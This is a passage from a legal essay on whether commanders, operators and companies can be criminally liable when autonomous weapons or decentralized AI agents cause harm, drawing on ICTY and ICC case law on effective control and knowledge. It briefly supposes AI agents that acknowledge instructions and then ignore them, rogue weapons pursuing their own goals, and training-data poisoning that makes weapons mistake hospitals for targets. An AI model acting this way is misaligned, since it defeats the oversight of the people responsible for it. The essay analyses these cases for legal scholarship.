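### Who carries out the attack

The argument so far has assumed that a weapon can perform a legal act. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, compares three theories of what an act is. The purely physical theory, which the criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy defends, counts any outward performance, whether or not anyone willed it, so a robot that moves its arm has acted even if a person moved the arm by remote control. The traditional theory requires a bodily movement, or a failure to move, that comes from a person's will. Its followers see an AI system's behaviour as the product of an algorithm that people created, however hard it is to predict. The third theory, common in Germany and the Netherlands, counts any conduct that has a social impact, but one writer Gaeta cites thinks AI systems do not yet have enough social meaning to qualify.

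Gaeta concludes that the person who uses an autonomous weapon always carries out the attack. The ICC's definition of the war crime of attacking civilians separates the act of directing an attack from the circumstance that the target was civilian. If a defective missile veers off and hits a house, the person who fired it has still carried out an attack, and Gaeta sees no reason to treat an autonomous weapon differently because an algorithm chose the target. The defect matters when the court decides whether the person who fired the missile is to blame.

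This helps with decentralized groups, because it may be impossible to tell which drone in case A attacked the ambulances. On Gaeta's view, the court does not need to identify the drone, because the commander who launched the swarm attacked the ambulances.

But her view also creates a difficulty for Buchan and Tsagourias. Command responsibility concerns other people's crimes. If a commander carries out an attack by launching a swarm, also charging him as the swarm's superior means accusing him of failing to prevent his own act. The doctrine better fits the commander's own superior, such as a general who may have failed to restrain him.

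### What the Orić appeal required

The difficulties described so far would arise even with a single autonomous weapon. A decentralized group adds another, because perhaps no single member's conduct amounts to the crime. The appeal in the case of Naser Orić, a commander in Srebrenica, shows how much a court needs to establish about the subordinate.

In the winter of 1992–93, guards and outsiders beat Serb prisoners at the Srebrenica police station and in a nearby building, and killed several of them. The trial judges convicted Orić without finding that any of these attackers were his subordinates, or that the guards belonged to the military police. The military police were holding the prisoners and had a duty to protect them, and Orić controlled the military police through his chiefs of staff. The judges therefore held the military police, "through its commanders", responsible for what the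 guards did and failed to do, and Orić responsible for not preventing it.

In *Prosecutor v. Naser Orić* (2008), the ICTY Appeals Chamber reversed Orić's conviction. The prosecution had to prove that one of Orić's subordinates was himself criminally responsible. The trial judges had discussed the duties of the military police as an entity, but had linked only one of its members, its commander Atif Krdžić, to the crimes. The prosecution argued that it was enough to identify the culprits as members of a group. The appeal judges held that culpable subordinates' "existence as such must be established", but did not decide how precisely a court must identify them.

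They then considered whether Krdžić could be guilty on any basis. Nobody had shown that he controlled the guards, so he was not liable as their superior. He had stayed away from the prison, so his presence could not have encouraged the guards. The trial judges had found that his absence "coincided" with more killings. They had not found that it had a substantial effect on the killings, or that he knew he was assisting the crimes by doing nothing. Without a finding that Krdžić was guilty, Orić's conviction could not stand. The trial judges had also erred by asking only whether Orić knew of the crimes, when they should have asked whether he knew or had reason to know of Krdžić's criminal conduct.

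The judgment is a serious obstacle to Buchan and Tsagourias's argument. They cite it to show that a commander need not know exactly who the perpetrators are, but in the same paragraph the judges insist that culpable subordinates must exist. The judgment is not conclusive, because the ICC does not have to follow the ICTY, and the judges had no reason to consider subordinates that could never be guilty.

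A prosecutor might be able to satisfy this requirement by attributing the crime to the group if one of its members certainly committed it and the evidence doesn't show which one. The Orić appeal leaves some room for a conviction in that situation. Emergent harm is different because no individual member committed a crime. In case A, a complete record of every message would show only mistaken reports and a composition rule that turned them into an attack. When people divide a crime among themselves, a court can combine their contributions because they shared a criminal plan. The drones coordinated, but there was no plan to attack ambulances.

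A prosecutor might instead call the whole swarm a single subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias's approach allows this, since the commander launched the swarm as one weapon and it did the physical act. But the trial judges in Orić reasoned in much the same way when they held the military police responsible as a body, and that reasoning failed on appeal. The ICC also tries only natural persons, so it cannot try even a human organization. Some national courts can convict a company, but the American rule that Spadaro describes bases the conviction on what people did on the company's behalf.

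### Crimes by the people who build and use agents

Spadaro would still apply command responsibility where the subordinate is a person who builds, programs or operates the weapon. Suppose an operator deliberately sends a swarm against a hospital, and his colonel learns of the plan and does nothing. The operator is the subordinate and the swarm is his weapon. In the Orić appeal, the judges held that a superior's control may pass through intermediaries, and that a subordinate's crime may consist of helping someone else commit one. A colonel could therefore also be held responsible for an engineer several ranks below him who knowingly helped the operator.

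But the human subordinate must have had a guilty mind. If the weapon's autonomy keeps the operator from knowing what it will attack, he may have committed no crime, in which case his superior is not liable either. Developers are even harder to hold responsible, because they usually work in peacetime and a war crime must be linked to an armed conflict. Gaeta thinks this rules out their liability in principle when a weapon fails. She notes that Marta Bo, who also studies autonomous weapons, disagrees. Bo argues that programmers keep some control over a weapon while others use it, and could be responsible if they could foresee the crime.

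Spadaro accepts that a first malfunction might lead to no convictions, but she points out that it puts both the operator and his superior on notice. The superior may then have to withdraw the weapon until it is fixed. If he does not, and the operator commits a war crime with it, the superior can be liable. This helps only to a limited extent, because an operator who knows that the weapon has failed once knows only that it could fail again, not that it will.

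A prosecutor can also charge a person who uses the agents as a perpetrator in his own right, which requires no subordinate. Coco distinguishes crimes that people commit with AI from harm that an AI system causes on its own. He imagines a cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts an enemy's training data so that the enemy's weapons will mistake hospitals for military targets. The specialist intends the deaths, and acting through an AI system does not protect him from liability. *Introduction*, Gaeta and Bo's overview of a group of articles on autonomous weapons, describes Bo's argument that a person can also commit a war crime by not halting an unlawful attack, if he can supervise the weapon, intervene and stop it. A person may not be able to do this with a swarm.

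### Why recklessness usually falls short

Most people who deploy a dangerous system do not want it to kill civilians. In another of Coco's examples, a general under pressure for results deploys a weapon that he knows has mistaken civilians for combatants before, and it destroys a school. We would naturally call this general reckless, meaning that he knowingly took a serious risk.

Recklessness is generally not enough for a conviction at the ICC, because Article 30 of its Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. Under Article 30, a person intends even a result he does not want if he is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Buchan and Tsagourias report that ICC judges have read this as excluding recklessness and requiring "virtual certainty".

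The three-drone team from the earlier calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose any one drone can trigger an attack, so that the team wrongly attacks a civilian truck 27.1% of the time. A commander who knows this and expects the team to meet one such truck takes a grave risk, but harm is far from certain. If he expects it to meet twenty, and the errors are independent, the chance that it will attack at least one is 1 − 0.729²⁰, or 99.8%. A court might accept a prosecutor's argument that this is virtual certainty. It might instead accept the defence's reply that the commander did not know that any particular target was civilian, and that the ICC's definition of the crime requires him to be aware that the target was civilian.

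Other courts have accepted a lower standard of intent. Gaeta reports that in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the ICTY seems to have required intent only for the act of attacking and accepted recklessness about whether the victims were civilians. A court in Bosnia and Herzegovina took a similar approach. Coco's general might therefore be guilty in a national court that followed these decisions but not guilty in The Hague.

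### Cases A, B and C

If Gaeta is right, the commander in case A carried out the attack on the ambulances, but he intended to destroy air-defence vehicles. He is guilty as a perpetrator at the ICC only if he knew that the swarm would attack ambulances, and nothing in the case suggests that he did. Carelessness could meet the "should have known" standard of Article 28, but on Spadaro's view that article does not apply, because no subordinate of his committed a crime. On Buchan and Tsagourias's view, the prosecution can continue, and the court must then decide whether he had effective control of the swarm. His own superior is in a safer position because, although the commander is certainly a subordinate, the superior is not responsible for a subordinate's crime if the commander committed none.

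Command responsibility can apply to case B only by analogy, though the company's control over its fleet does resemble the command system on which Buchan and Tsagourias rely. But no agent meant to destroy patient records, and national prosecutors would look first at the employees. National criminal law is often less demanding than the Rome Statute, since many countries punish people who kill through serious negligence. Gaeta describes how an American court convicted a Tesla driver whose car, on Autopilot, ran a red light near Los Angeles in 2019 and killed two people. The driver had a duty to stay alert even when the car was driving itself. If patients died because the fleet deleted files in use, a prosecutor could make a similar argument against an engineer whose job was to watch the fleet and who ignored signs of the deletions.

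Even Buchan and Tsagourias's argument does not apply to case C, because there is no command system. No one launched the network the way a commander launches a swarm. Each agent's repeated requests were harmless on their own, and the prescription service would still have failed if any one agent had sent none. An owner who knew that the tip would bring down the service, and spread it for that reason, could be prosecuted for his own conduct, but no one in case C did this.

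## Effective control over a group with no leader

If a court agreed with Buchan and Tsagourias that AI agents can be subordinates who commit crimes, the prosecution would still have to prove that the accused had effective control over them. The accused could have such control even if no agent leads the group, because a human superior may stand outside it, much as a manager can be in charge of a team of equals who divide the work among themselves.

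### The ability to prevent or punish

The legal test comes from the appeal in the Čelebići prison camp case. Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp, argued that only a commander with formal authority over the guards, or equivalent control, could be liable for their crimes. The appeal judges disagreed and held that control in fact is enough if it gives the superior "the material ability to prevent or punish" the crimes, according to the ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Čelebići Case* (2001), the summary that the presiding judge read out in court.

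Another defendant, Zejnil Delalić, had allegedly coordinated Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces in the area. The trial judges acquitted him because he did not have enough command and control over the camp and its guards. The prosecution argued on appeal that influence over the perpetrators should be enough to make someone their superior. The appeal judges rejected this too and upheld the acquittal. In the full judgment, which Case Matrix Network excerpts, they held that even "substantial influence" is not enough if it falls short of the ability to prevent or punish.

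Formal authority is evidence of control but does not prove it. Vidoje Blagojević formally commanded all the members of a Bosnian Serb brigade, but his trial judges found that he had no effective control over one of them, Momir Nikolić. The IRMCT's digest includes a ruling that uses this example and keeps the burden of proof on the prosecution even when the accused had formal authority.

The accused must also have had control at the right time, which at the ICC means at least when the crimes were about to happen. The control may be temporary or pass through intermediaries, and two superiors may each have control over the same perpetrator.

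A person who can stop someone else is not automatically that person's superior. The Čelebići appeal judges imagined two prison guards of equal rank, one of whom could restrain the other by physical strength or force of personality. They did not think the doctrine was meant for the guard with this influence, because he is not senior to the other in any hierarchy, formal or informal. In a 2014 appeal by the Rwandan general Augustin Bizimungu, the judges confirmed that the ability to prevent or punish crimes amounts to effective control only if a superior-subordinate relationship already exists.

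### Signs of control in software

Judges usually have to infer control from circumstances. When ICC pre-trial judges confirmed the charges against Bemba in 2009, they listed eight facts that may indicate control. Most of these facts have some equivalent for AI agents.

| Sign of control over troops | Nearest equivalent for AI agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Official position | Being the named operator or administrator | Yes, but a title proves little in either setting |
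| Power to give orders | Permission to send the agents instructions | Yes |
| Capacity to ensure that troops carry out the orders | Instructions that reliably change what the group does | In principle, but hard to show for a decentralized group |
| Place in the military structure, and actual tasks | Access rights, and what the person did with them | Yes, often with better records |
| Capacity to order units into combat | Power to launch the agents or start a task | Yes |
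| Capacity to reassign units or change the command structure | Power to change the composition rule or which agents exchange messages | Yes, and it may be easier than with troops |
| Power to promote, replace, remove or discipline | Power to replace agents, delete them or change their permissions | Partly, because discipline has no real equivalent |
| Authority to send forces in and withdraw them at any moment | Power to deploy the agents and to recall them or switch them off | Only if the command arrives in time |

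The judges described such signs as "more a matter of evidence than of substantive law", so a court does not decide the question by counting them. A person who showed seven of the eight signs could still lack control if the group ignored his orders.

Because the test for effective control is the ability to prevent *or* punish, a commander's power to punish a soldier's crime can help to establish control, even if the commander arrived too late to stop it. Agents cannot be disciplined in this way. A developer can retrain or delete an agent that has done harm, but this only makes further harm less likely. Control over agents therefore depends almost entirely on whether someone could have prevented the harm.

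### The general and the El Mujahedin detachment

The most useful precedent for decentralized groups concerns a unit that fought alongside an army but largely ran itself. Enver Hadžihasanović commanded the 3rd Corps of the Bosnian government army until 1 November 1993. Foreign Muslim volunteers, known as mujahedin, had begun arriving in central Bosnia in 1992, and some fought alongside his troops. ICTY's *Judgement Summary For Rasim Delić* (2008) recounts that Hadžihasanović proposed organizing them into a detachment within the army on 12 August 1993. The army's commander, Rasim Delić, authorized the El Mujahedin detachment the next day.

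Members of the detachment took six Croat civilians hostage on 15 October, although Hadžihasanović's deputy had explicitly warned them against it. When army officers threatened to attack unless the detachment released the captives, its members responded by abducting five more civilians on the 19th. They ignored an order to release these five, and on the 21st they killed one of them, Dragan Popović. The trial judges convicted Hadžihasanović of failing to prevent the murder and the cruel treatment of the captives.

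In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Enver Hadžihasanović and Amir Kubura* (2008), the Appeals Chamber reversed those convictions, though Hadžihasanović remained guilty over other soldiers' mistreatment of prisoners at a music school in Zenica. The judges examined each piece of evidence for his control over the detachment.

The trial judges had relied partly on three orders placing the detachment under other units. The detachment refused to obey the first. It obeyed the second, dated 6 September, and then took part in several operations, but the appeal judges saw that order as an attempt to exercise control, which was not enough to show that the corps had control. The third order came after Hadžihasanović had left his post.

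The joint operations did not show effective control either, because the detachment fought on its own terms. Officers had to send negotiators to find out whether it would take part. Its members lived in a separate camp, the corps did not know who they were, and the detachment sometimes left the battlefield without reporting what had happened. One brigade commander testified that its independent behaviour caused heavy losses in his own unit, which had 16 dead and 78 wounded in a day. Some evidence did suggest control. In October the detachment's representatives told another commander that they were ready to fight but believed they needed an order from the corps. Still, the judges found that the detachment cooperated with the corps but was not under its effective control, as the trial judges had found for the period before the detachment became official.

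The trial judges had also reasoned that nobody forced the corps to use the detachment, so its commanders accepted the consequences by using it. Many people would apply the same argument to a company that profits from AI agents it cannot fully control. The appeal judges agreed that benefiting from such a group might create some other form of responsibility, if the prosecution properly charged it. But the benefit did not help prove control, because commanders can benefit from a group that is not under their command.

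The trial judges also reasoned that nobody else had authority over the detachment. This was doubtful, since Muslim clerics had twice influenced its members when the army's orders had failed. The appeal judges held that it would be irrelevant even if true, because effective control "cannot be established by process of elimination". This may be the most important holding for decentralized AI. After a disaster there will be pressure to blame whoever came closest to being in charge, but under this ruling that person may still not have had effective control.

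The trial judges had found that the corps could have freed the hostages only by force, and faulted Hadžihasanović for not using it. He replied that a commander who has to attack a group cannot be in control of it. The appeal judges did not accept this as a general rule. Vahid Karavelić, another corps commander, had attacked some of his own subordinates in 1993, and the judges thought that a commander's use of force against his men may even show that he can prevent and punish their crimes.

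The need for force therefore does not settle whether a commander had control, and a court has to look at what kind of force was necessary. Hadžihasanović's troops would have had to attack a camp full of men with automatic rifles and rocket launchers, at the risk of killing the hostages, which is more than a police operation against a few disobedient soldiers. The judges thought this resembled rescuing hostages from an enemy.

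### The same detachment two years later

In September 2008, less than five months after that judgment, other judges at the tribunal found that Delić had controlled the same detachment in 1995. By then it had about 1,000 fighters. That summer its members beat twelve captured Bosnian Serbs and gave them electric shocks. Two of the three judges held Delić responsible for failing to prevent or punish this cruel treatment and sentenced him to three years in prison.

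The majority gave its reasons in the full judgment (ICTY, 2008). The army had become better organized since 1993. The detachment now followed the tactical parts of its combat orders, never went into action without authorization, and normally explained any departure from an order. The authorities had brought criminal proceedings against some of its foreign members, though not for war crimes. Several witnesses testified that nothing could be done to discipline the detachment, but the majority answered that nobody had tried. The detachment also disbanded when Delić ordered it to in December 1995.

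Judge Bakone Justice Moloto, dissenting, saw only closer cooperation between the army and the detachment. The army usually obtained the detachment's agreement before giving it an order, and he considered this incompatible with a system of command. The detachment ignored orders on handing over prisoners and refused to let officers into its camp. Attempts to punish its members failed. For example, the suspects in the 1994 killing of Paul Goodall, a British aid worker, escaped from custody. Even disbanding the detachment required the consent of its ruling council, the *shura*, and Moloto thought the army had used awards to win its members over. He took Delić's inaction as confirmation that Delić lacked control.

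Delić's lawyers relied heavily on this dissent. At the appeal hearing in January 2010, they listed signs that control is absent, including disobedience, a group's freedom to decide whether to fight, erratic behaviour, an independent power to take decisions, and an undeveloped or dysfunctional chain of command (ICTY, 2010, transcript). Delić died before the appeal judges could rule, so they never decided which reading of the facts was right (Detektor, *ICTY appellate proceedings against Rasim Delic terminated*, 2010).

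The two outcomes could be consistent, because the detachment may have become more obedient between 1993 and 1995. But Moloto's view is more convincing on the central point. The detachment's obedience in battle is weak evidence that it would have obeyed an order to stop beating prisoners. Similarly, a fleet of AI agents could carry out its assigned work reliably and still disregard an instruction to leave certain files alone. Moloto's inference from Delić's inaction is not strong, however, since a commander who does nothing may be powerless or may not care.

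### Whether an off switch is control

If the power to disband a detachment is a sign of control, the power to switch off a group of agents presumably is too. It may even be better evidence, because an operator does not normally have to persuade the agents first, but it is not enough by itself to establish effective control.

The ability to stop a drone swarm matters if the person who has it already has authority over the swarm, for example because he launched it and assigns its tasks. An enemy with a powerful jammer could bring down every drone, and the company that provides the communications link could cut that link. Both may be able to prevent an attack, but neither is the swarm's superior, just as a prison guard isn't another guard's commander merely because he is stronger.

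The switch also has to work in time. Suppose that in case A, 20 seconds pass between the first doubtful identification and the attack on the ambulances. The operator needs 15 seconds to notice the problem and decide what to do, and his command takes another 10 seconds to reach enough drones. The swarm stops five seconds after the attack, so he can prevent a second attack but not the first.

A prosecutor could reply that a human commander cannot stop a soldier from pulling the trigger either. In the Hadžihasanović appeal, the prosecution argued that a superior with a stable basis of control does not lose it just because he can do nothing in one situation. The judges found that Hadžihasanović had no effective control to begin with, so this argument did not decide the case. The argument seems right for soldiers, because their commander can train them beforehand and punish them afterwards. For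 drones, it has to rest almost entirely on what the commander could have done beforehand.

The ICTY appeal judges' distinction between a police operation and a battle is useful for drones as well. An operator who lands his drones by pressing a button is doing something like calling a few soldiers to order. But if the drones no longer respond and his own side has to shoot them down, he is treating them as he would an enemy's drones, and his ability to destroy them is poor evidence that he controls them.

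### Weapons that are supervised, out of contact or rogue

An operator may also exercise control by setting limits in advance. Buchan and Tsagourias distinguish two levels of command. At the macro level, a commander makes sure that his subordinates generally operate within the law and his command. At the micro level, he deals with a particular subordinate or situation. They argue that micro-level command is possible only if macro-level command is in place and working.

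On this account, a commander can control a supervised weapon at both levels. If a weapon is out of contact, as Stuxnet was, he can no longer intervene in particular situations, and any remaining control must come from limits people built into it before its release. Rogue weapons, which pursue their own goals, are the exception.

The out-of-contact weapon is hard to reconcile with the rule on timing. The commander can change the weapon or decide not to use it only until he releases it. If it commits what would be a crime a week later, he cannot prevent the crime when it is about to happen and has no real way to punish the weapon afterwards. A court could decide that his control at release is enough, but the complaint would then be about his decision to release the weapon, which fits better with Gaeta's view that he carried out the attack himself.

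If courts extended command responsibility to machines, a commander who deliberately sent out a weapon he could not recall might avoid the liability as a superior that he would risk by keeping a communications link open. Courts would probably have to address this problem, perhaps by treating a deliberate surrender of control differently from a loss of control.

### Setting the rules and giving orders

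The limits on a decentralized group include its rules of interaction. An operator may still have effective control over a swarm even if, as Verbruggen points out, they can change how individual drones behave but cannot command the swarm as such. Under the Čelebići test, the means of control do not matter, and changing a composition rule may prevent a great deal of harm.

In the earlier calculation, each drone in a team of three mistakes a civilian truck for a military one 10% of the time. If any one drone can trigger an attack, and the team meets 100 civilian trucks in a month, it will wrongly attack about 27 of them on average. If the commander changes the rule so that all three drones must agree, the average falls to 0.1. The change prevents nearly all the wrongful attacks, even though he cannot predict which trucks it will save. Someone who has authority over the team and can make this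 change at any time has a good claim to be in control of it.

Suppose instead that every mistake comes from a faulty map that all three drones use. The commander orders the stricter rule, and each drone confirms that it has adopted it. The team still attacks about ten of the 100 trucks, as many as under the old rule, because all three drones always make the same mistakes.

This differs from the El Mujahedin detachment's refusals because no drone disobeyed. A language-model agent could cause a similar problem by acknowledging an instruction, restating it correctly and then continuing as before. In either case, a log full of orders and confirmations might look like strong evidence of control. A court that followed Hadžihasanović would also examine what the group did next and whether the orders affected the conduct that caused the harm.

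Writing a group's rules before deployment is weaker evidence of control than being able to change them during the operation. The army created the El Mujahedin detachment as an official unit and placed it in the command structure, but the appeal judges still required proof that Hadžihasanović could prevent or punish its crimes. Likewise, a designer may determine how a swarm makes decisions but have no power over it once it is in the air.

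### When a programmer counts as a commander

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat developers as possible commanders. The Čelebići test does not rule this out. According to a trial judgment in Case Matrix Network's collection, even a person without rank who commands a small group of men may qualify as a commander.

Most programmers would fail the effective control test because their influence comes too early. Someone who finished a swarm's targeting software two years before an attack may have influenced the result more than anyone else, but he could not stop the swarm when it was about to attack. His earlier work does not make him a superior, though it might support a different charge if he had the necessary guilty mind.

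Whether a programmer on duty during the mission counts as a superior depends less on his job title than on whether he can act on his own authority. A court could regard him as a superior alongside the military commander if he watches the swarm, can change its rules or ground it, and has authority over how it operates. If he can use the controls only when the commander tells him to, he is more like the commander's subordinate.

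Suppliers often keep some power over a system after selling it, such as the ability to withdraw a licence. The trial of Momčilo Perišić, who had been chief of staff of the Yugoslav army, suggests that such power is not enough for effective control. He could end the contracts of officers serving with the Bosnian Serb army, suspend their salaries and affect their promotions. The trial judges accepted that he could influence these officers but doubted that he could control them, partly because he could not give them binding orders. A supplier that can cut off a customer's agents but cannot tell them what to do has similar power.

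Control may also be divided so that nobody has enough of it. For example, a commander might choose a swarm's mission but be unable to change its composition rule, while a contractor can change the rule but cannot see or stop the mission. The tribunals allow several superiors to be liable for the same crime, but each must have effective control. Nothing in these judgments suggests that a court can combine two people's partial control to convict them both.

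### Control in the three test cases

In case A, whether the commander had effective control depends mainly on whether he stayed in contact with the swarm. Unlike the El Mujahedin detachment, the drones did not negotiate with him or decide for themselves whether to join the battle, so they were more like an ordinary unit. If he could recall them or tighten their composition rule throughout the mission, and they reliably responded, a court that accepted drones as subordinates should find effective control. This holds even if he had too little time to save the ambulances in the last few seconds, provided that he could have prevented the attack earlier. If the swarm was out of contact from launch, he probably lacked effective control when the attack was about to happen.

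Control is easiest to establish in case B because the company can read every message, switch off the whole fleet, and decide which agents can delete files. Unless the agents erased the hospital's records almost instantly, someone at the company could have stopped them. The money the company earns from the fleet is irrelevant to whether it had control.

The harder task in case B is finding the right person, because command responsibility applies to individuals. An engineer may hold the password to the off switch but need a manager's permission to use it. The manager could then have effective control without logging in, since control can pass through intermediaries. A director who only influenced the engineering budget would not have effective control. Even to the manager, command responsibility would apply only by analogy.

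In case C, nobody had effective control of the group. Switching off a single agent would not have saved the prescription service. All the owners acting together could have saved it, but they had no common body that could decide to do so. The most prominent owner does not become their superior just because there is no other candidate.

An owner of very many agents is a harder case. Suppose the service can handle 10,000 requests a minute. Pharmacies send 6,000 and the agents add 5,000, of which 1,500 come from agents belonging to one firm. The firm had the ability to prevent the harm, because switching off its own agents would have reduced the total to 9,500, but it had no authority over the other owners' agents. It was at most the superior of its own agents, and their 1,500 requests would not have overloaded the service without the requests from the other owners' agents.

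A person might also influence the network by planting agents in it, as Ashery and colleagues did when they made their groups switch letters. Under Čelebići, even substantial influence of this kind would not amount to effective control unless the person could also prevent or punish crimes by the other agents and was senior to them in some kind of hierarchy. Whoever hosts the network could shut it down, but agents that had already learned the tip might keep resending their requests. Nobody would call the prescription service the agents' commander, even though it might have been able to block all their requests.

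## What the person in charge knew or should have known

To hold a superior with effective control liable, the prosecution must also prove that he knew or should have known about the crimes. The company in case B could have switched off its fleet at any time, but it probably would not have done so while the fleet seemed to be working.

International courts use four standards of knowledge, listed below from hardest to easiest to prove. The example for each is a superior whose agents have begun to harm civilians.

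| Standard | Where it applies | What the prosecution must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | All the courts discussed here | He was aware of the crimes | He reads an alert about the harm and understands it |
| "Consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes | ICC, Article 28(b), civilian superiors | Clear information reached him and he chose to ignore it | He sees an alert headed "Agents harming civilians" and decides not to open it |
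| "Had reason to know" | Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals | He had information alarming enough to call for further inquiry | The alert sits unread among his other mail |
| "Should have known" | ICC, Article 28(a), military commanders | A reasonable commander in his position would have found out | Nobody set up any alerts, though a careful commander would have |

Prosecutors can prove actual knowledge with circumstantial evidence, such as the number of crimes, how long they continued and where the commander was at the time. But Buchan and Tsagourias point out that knowledge must be the only reasonable inference from that evidence.

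The difference between the last two standards is less certain than it looks in the table. In 2009, ICC pre-trial judges in the Bemba case read "should have known" as requiring a commander to actively find out what the troops are doing, even if no information about crimes is available. According to Buchan and Tsagourias, the trial judges did not address the question.

### What puts a superior on notice

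In the Čelebići appeal, the prosecution argued that a superior "had reason to know" if he lacked information because he had seriously neglected his duty to obtain it. The ICTY (2001) judges rejected this argument and held that the tribunal's statute punishes a failure to act on knowledge, not a failure to acquire it. They also found no general duty to know in the post-war cases. In one of those cases, the court had said that the industrialist Hermann Röchling had a duty to keep himself informed about the deportees who worked for him. But he had also seen their prisoners' uniforms when he inspected his factories, so he was on notice even without such a duty.

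A commander who never sets up a monitoring system may therefore face military discipline but is not necessarily guilty of a crime. The judges made one exception, which is that a court may presume a superior knew if he had the means to find out and deliberately refrained.

The judges required little information, however. It can be general or oral, and it need not come from a monitoring system. A commander may be on notice if he has heard that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission. He need not have read the information, as long as it was available to him.

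ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaskic* (2004) recounts that trial judges sentenced Tihomir Blaškić, the commander of the Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia, to 45 years for ordering crimes and, as a commander, failing to prevent or punish them. The trial judges had interpreted "had reason to know" differently from the Čelebići judges. According to IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard*, a digest of the tribunals' rulings, the appeal judges corrected them and held that Čelebići had settled the question. The digest also reports that in the 2002 appeal of Ignace Bagilishema, a Rwandan mayor, the judges advised trial courts not to describe this standard as negligence. They added that knowing about the general situation is different from having information that one's own subordinates might commit crimes.

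Separate pieces of information can together establish what a person in charge knew or should have known, as in the case of Milorad Krnojelac. He ran the KP Dom prison in the Bosnian town of Foča for fifteen months in 1992 and 1993. He knew that the prison held non-Serbs because of their ethnicity, he often spoke with inmates about their conditions, and many of them had obvious injuries. On 8 July 1993, he saw a guard beat Ekrem Zeković, who had just tried to escape.

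The trial judges accepted that Krnojelac knew of beatings but acquitted him of responsibility for torture, which requires a particular purpose, such as punishing someone or extracting information. They thought that the beating of one man, Zeković, for such a purpose did not give Krnojelac reason to know that guards had tortured others. The ICTY appeal judges reversed the acquittal in 2003. They agreed that the attack on Zeković did not prove that Krnojelac knew of other torture, but they found that the attack, together with everything else he had seen and heard, was alarming enough that he should have investigated.

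Under the same judgment, however, a superior who knows about a lesser offence is not automatically on notice of a more serious one. Something must alert him to what makes it more serious, in this case the purpose of the beatings.

For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of an unstable soldier is probably a model that ignored its instructions in testing. By analogy with Krnojelac, it matters which instructions the model ignored. If the company in case B knew only that its agents sometimes copied files without permission, it had little reason to expect them to erase a hospital's records. If the agents had twice deleted files that clients were using, and engineers had restored the files from backups, the company had been warned of that risk.

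### When past offences are a warning

Amir Kubura, Hadžihasanović's co-defendant, commanded a brigade whose soldiers plundered villages around Ovnak in June 1993. He knew about it and punished nobody. On 4 November, his soldiers plundered the town of Vareš. The trial judges reasoned that because he had not punished the first plunder, he must have realized that his men were likely to plunder again.

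The ICTY (2008) appeal judges held that courts cannot draw this inference automatically and must look at the circumstances. Past offences may be alarming enough to require further inquiry, especially if they went unpunished, because soldiers are likely to take impunity as acceptance or even encouragement. But in Kubura's case, the two episodes were about five months and 40 kilometres apart, and the prosecution could not show that he was responsible for any plunder in between. Krnojelac, by contrast, had received many warnings in a single prison.

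The judges found that Kubura had reason to know of the Vareš plunder only after it had begun, when he received orders to stop it. He withdrew his troops the same day. The timing matters because, according to the IRMCT digest, the duty to prevent a crime begins when a superior knows or has reason to know that it is about to happen, while the duty to punish begins only after the crime.

AI agents are unlikely to be encouraged by impunity in the way soldiers are, though an agent that learns from its own records or from other agents may keep a bad habit that nobody corrected. The time and distance between incidents also matter less for software, because if a model mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher in June, an unchanged copy may well make the same mistake in November, 40 kilometres away. Five months without plunder is some evidence that soldiers will behave, but a commander cannot infer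 how a drone will respond to an ambulance from five months in which it did not encounter one.

A software update may remove an old fault or add a new one, so it can make past incidents a poorer guide to how the weapon will behave. But Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander who has access to software that is better at telling civilian networks from military ones, and does not install it, should know that the old version is more likely to attack civilians. They would also treat a misidentified target in a training exercise as a warning, or a report by the press or a security company that the weapon was defective.

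With a decentralized group, it matters whether the earlier incident involved the group or only one member. If the swarm had attacked a row of dummy ambulances in an exercise before case A, after one drone's doubtful report spread to the others, the commander would have had a clear warning. If he had seen only tests of single drones, and each had recognized ambulances 99 times out of 100, he would have had much less reason to expect the attack.

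### Reports that arrive too fast or in too great a number

Buchan and Tsagourias imagine a weapon that reports its selected target to its commander before it attacks. If it reports a civilian network as its target and then attacks it, a court can reasonably infer that the commander knew what was about to happen. The court cannot infer this if the reports were incomplete, unintelligible, or too large and complex to manage. It may also be hard to infer if the weapon attacked within nanoseconds of reporting. If the report arrives after the attack, the commander learns that a crime has occurred, but too late to prevent it.

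The company in case B has access to every message in its fleet, but people could not read them all in practice. Suppose it has 5,000 agents and each sends 200 messages a day. At ten seconds per message, reading one day's million messages would take about 2,800 hours, a full day's work for roughly 350 people.

Čelebići does not clearly settle whether the company's managers are on notice of everything in those messages. The information was available to them, and under the judgment a superior can be on notice of available information without having read it. Taken literally, this would put an operator on notice of every line his software writes. But the judges also said that a court must consider the superior's particular situation, and a warning that nobody could have found in time was hardly available in practice.

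If a filter picks out 20 suspicious messages a day and emails them to a manager, he can easily read them all, so he has reason to know what they contain even if he leaves them unopened. Under Article 28(b), an unopened email is weaker evidence against him, unless the subject line described the problem or he had asked colleagues to stop sending him such emails.

### Whether choosing such a system is culpable

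If a superior cannot follow what his agents are doing because he chose agents that nobody could follow, his reasons matter under the tribunals' approach. A commander who turns off the logs to avoid learning of crimes has deliberately avoided knowledge, and a court may presume that he knew. One who uses a very fast swarm because nothing slower can stop incoming missiles has not deliberately avoided knowledge. The managers of a company that leaves out monitoring to save money fall somewhere in between. They may have been careless, but carelessness alone does not give them reason to know.

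"Should have known" is a more demanding standard for the commander. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that he cannot excuse himself by saying he did not understand the technology, and that he must scrutinize the information the weapon provides instead of just trusting it. If he does this and reaches a wrong but reasonable conclusion, he is not liable. They accept that when a weapon learns and adapts in new surroundings, it may be unreasonable to expect him to know that a crime will occur. But they argue that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon where he has no control over it, cannot reliably predict its behavior or has not tested it.

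These last two points are hard to combine into a case against the commander. The test in Article 28(a) is whether he should have known that his forces were committing crimes or about to commit them. If no inquiry could have revealed that the swarm would attack the ambulances, it is difficult to say he should have known, however irresponsible it was to launch it.

A court could treat people who make themselves unable to know something as if they had known it. Many legal systems do something similar with a drunk driver who says he was too drunk to notice a red light. But the Čelebići judges presumed knowledge only where a superior had deliberately avoided it.

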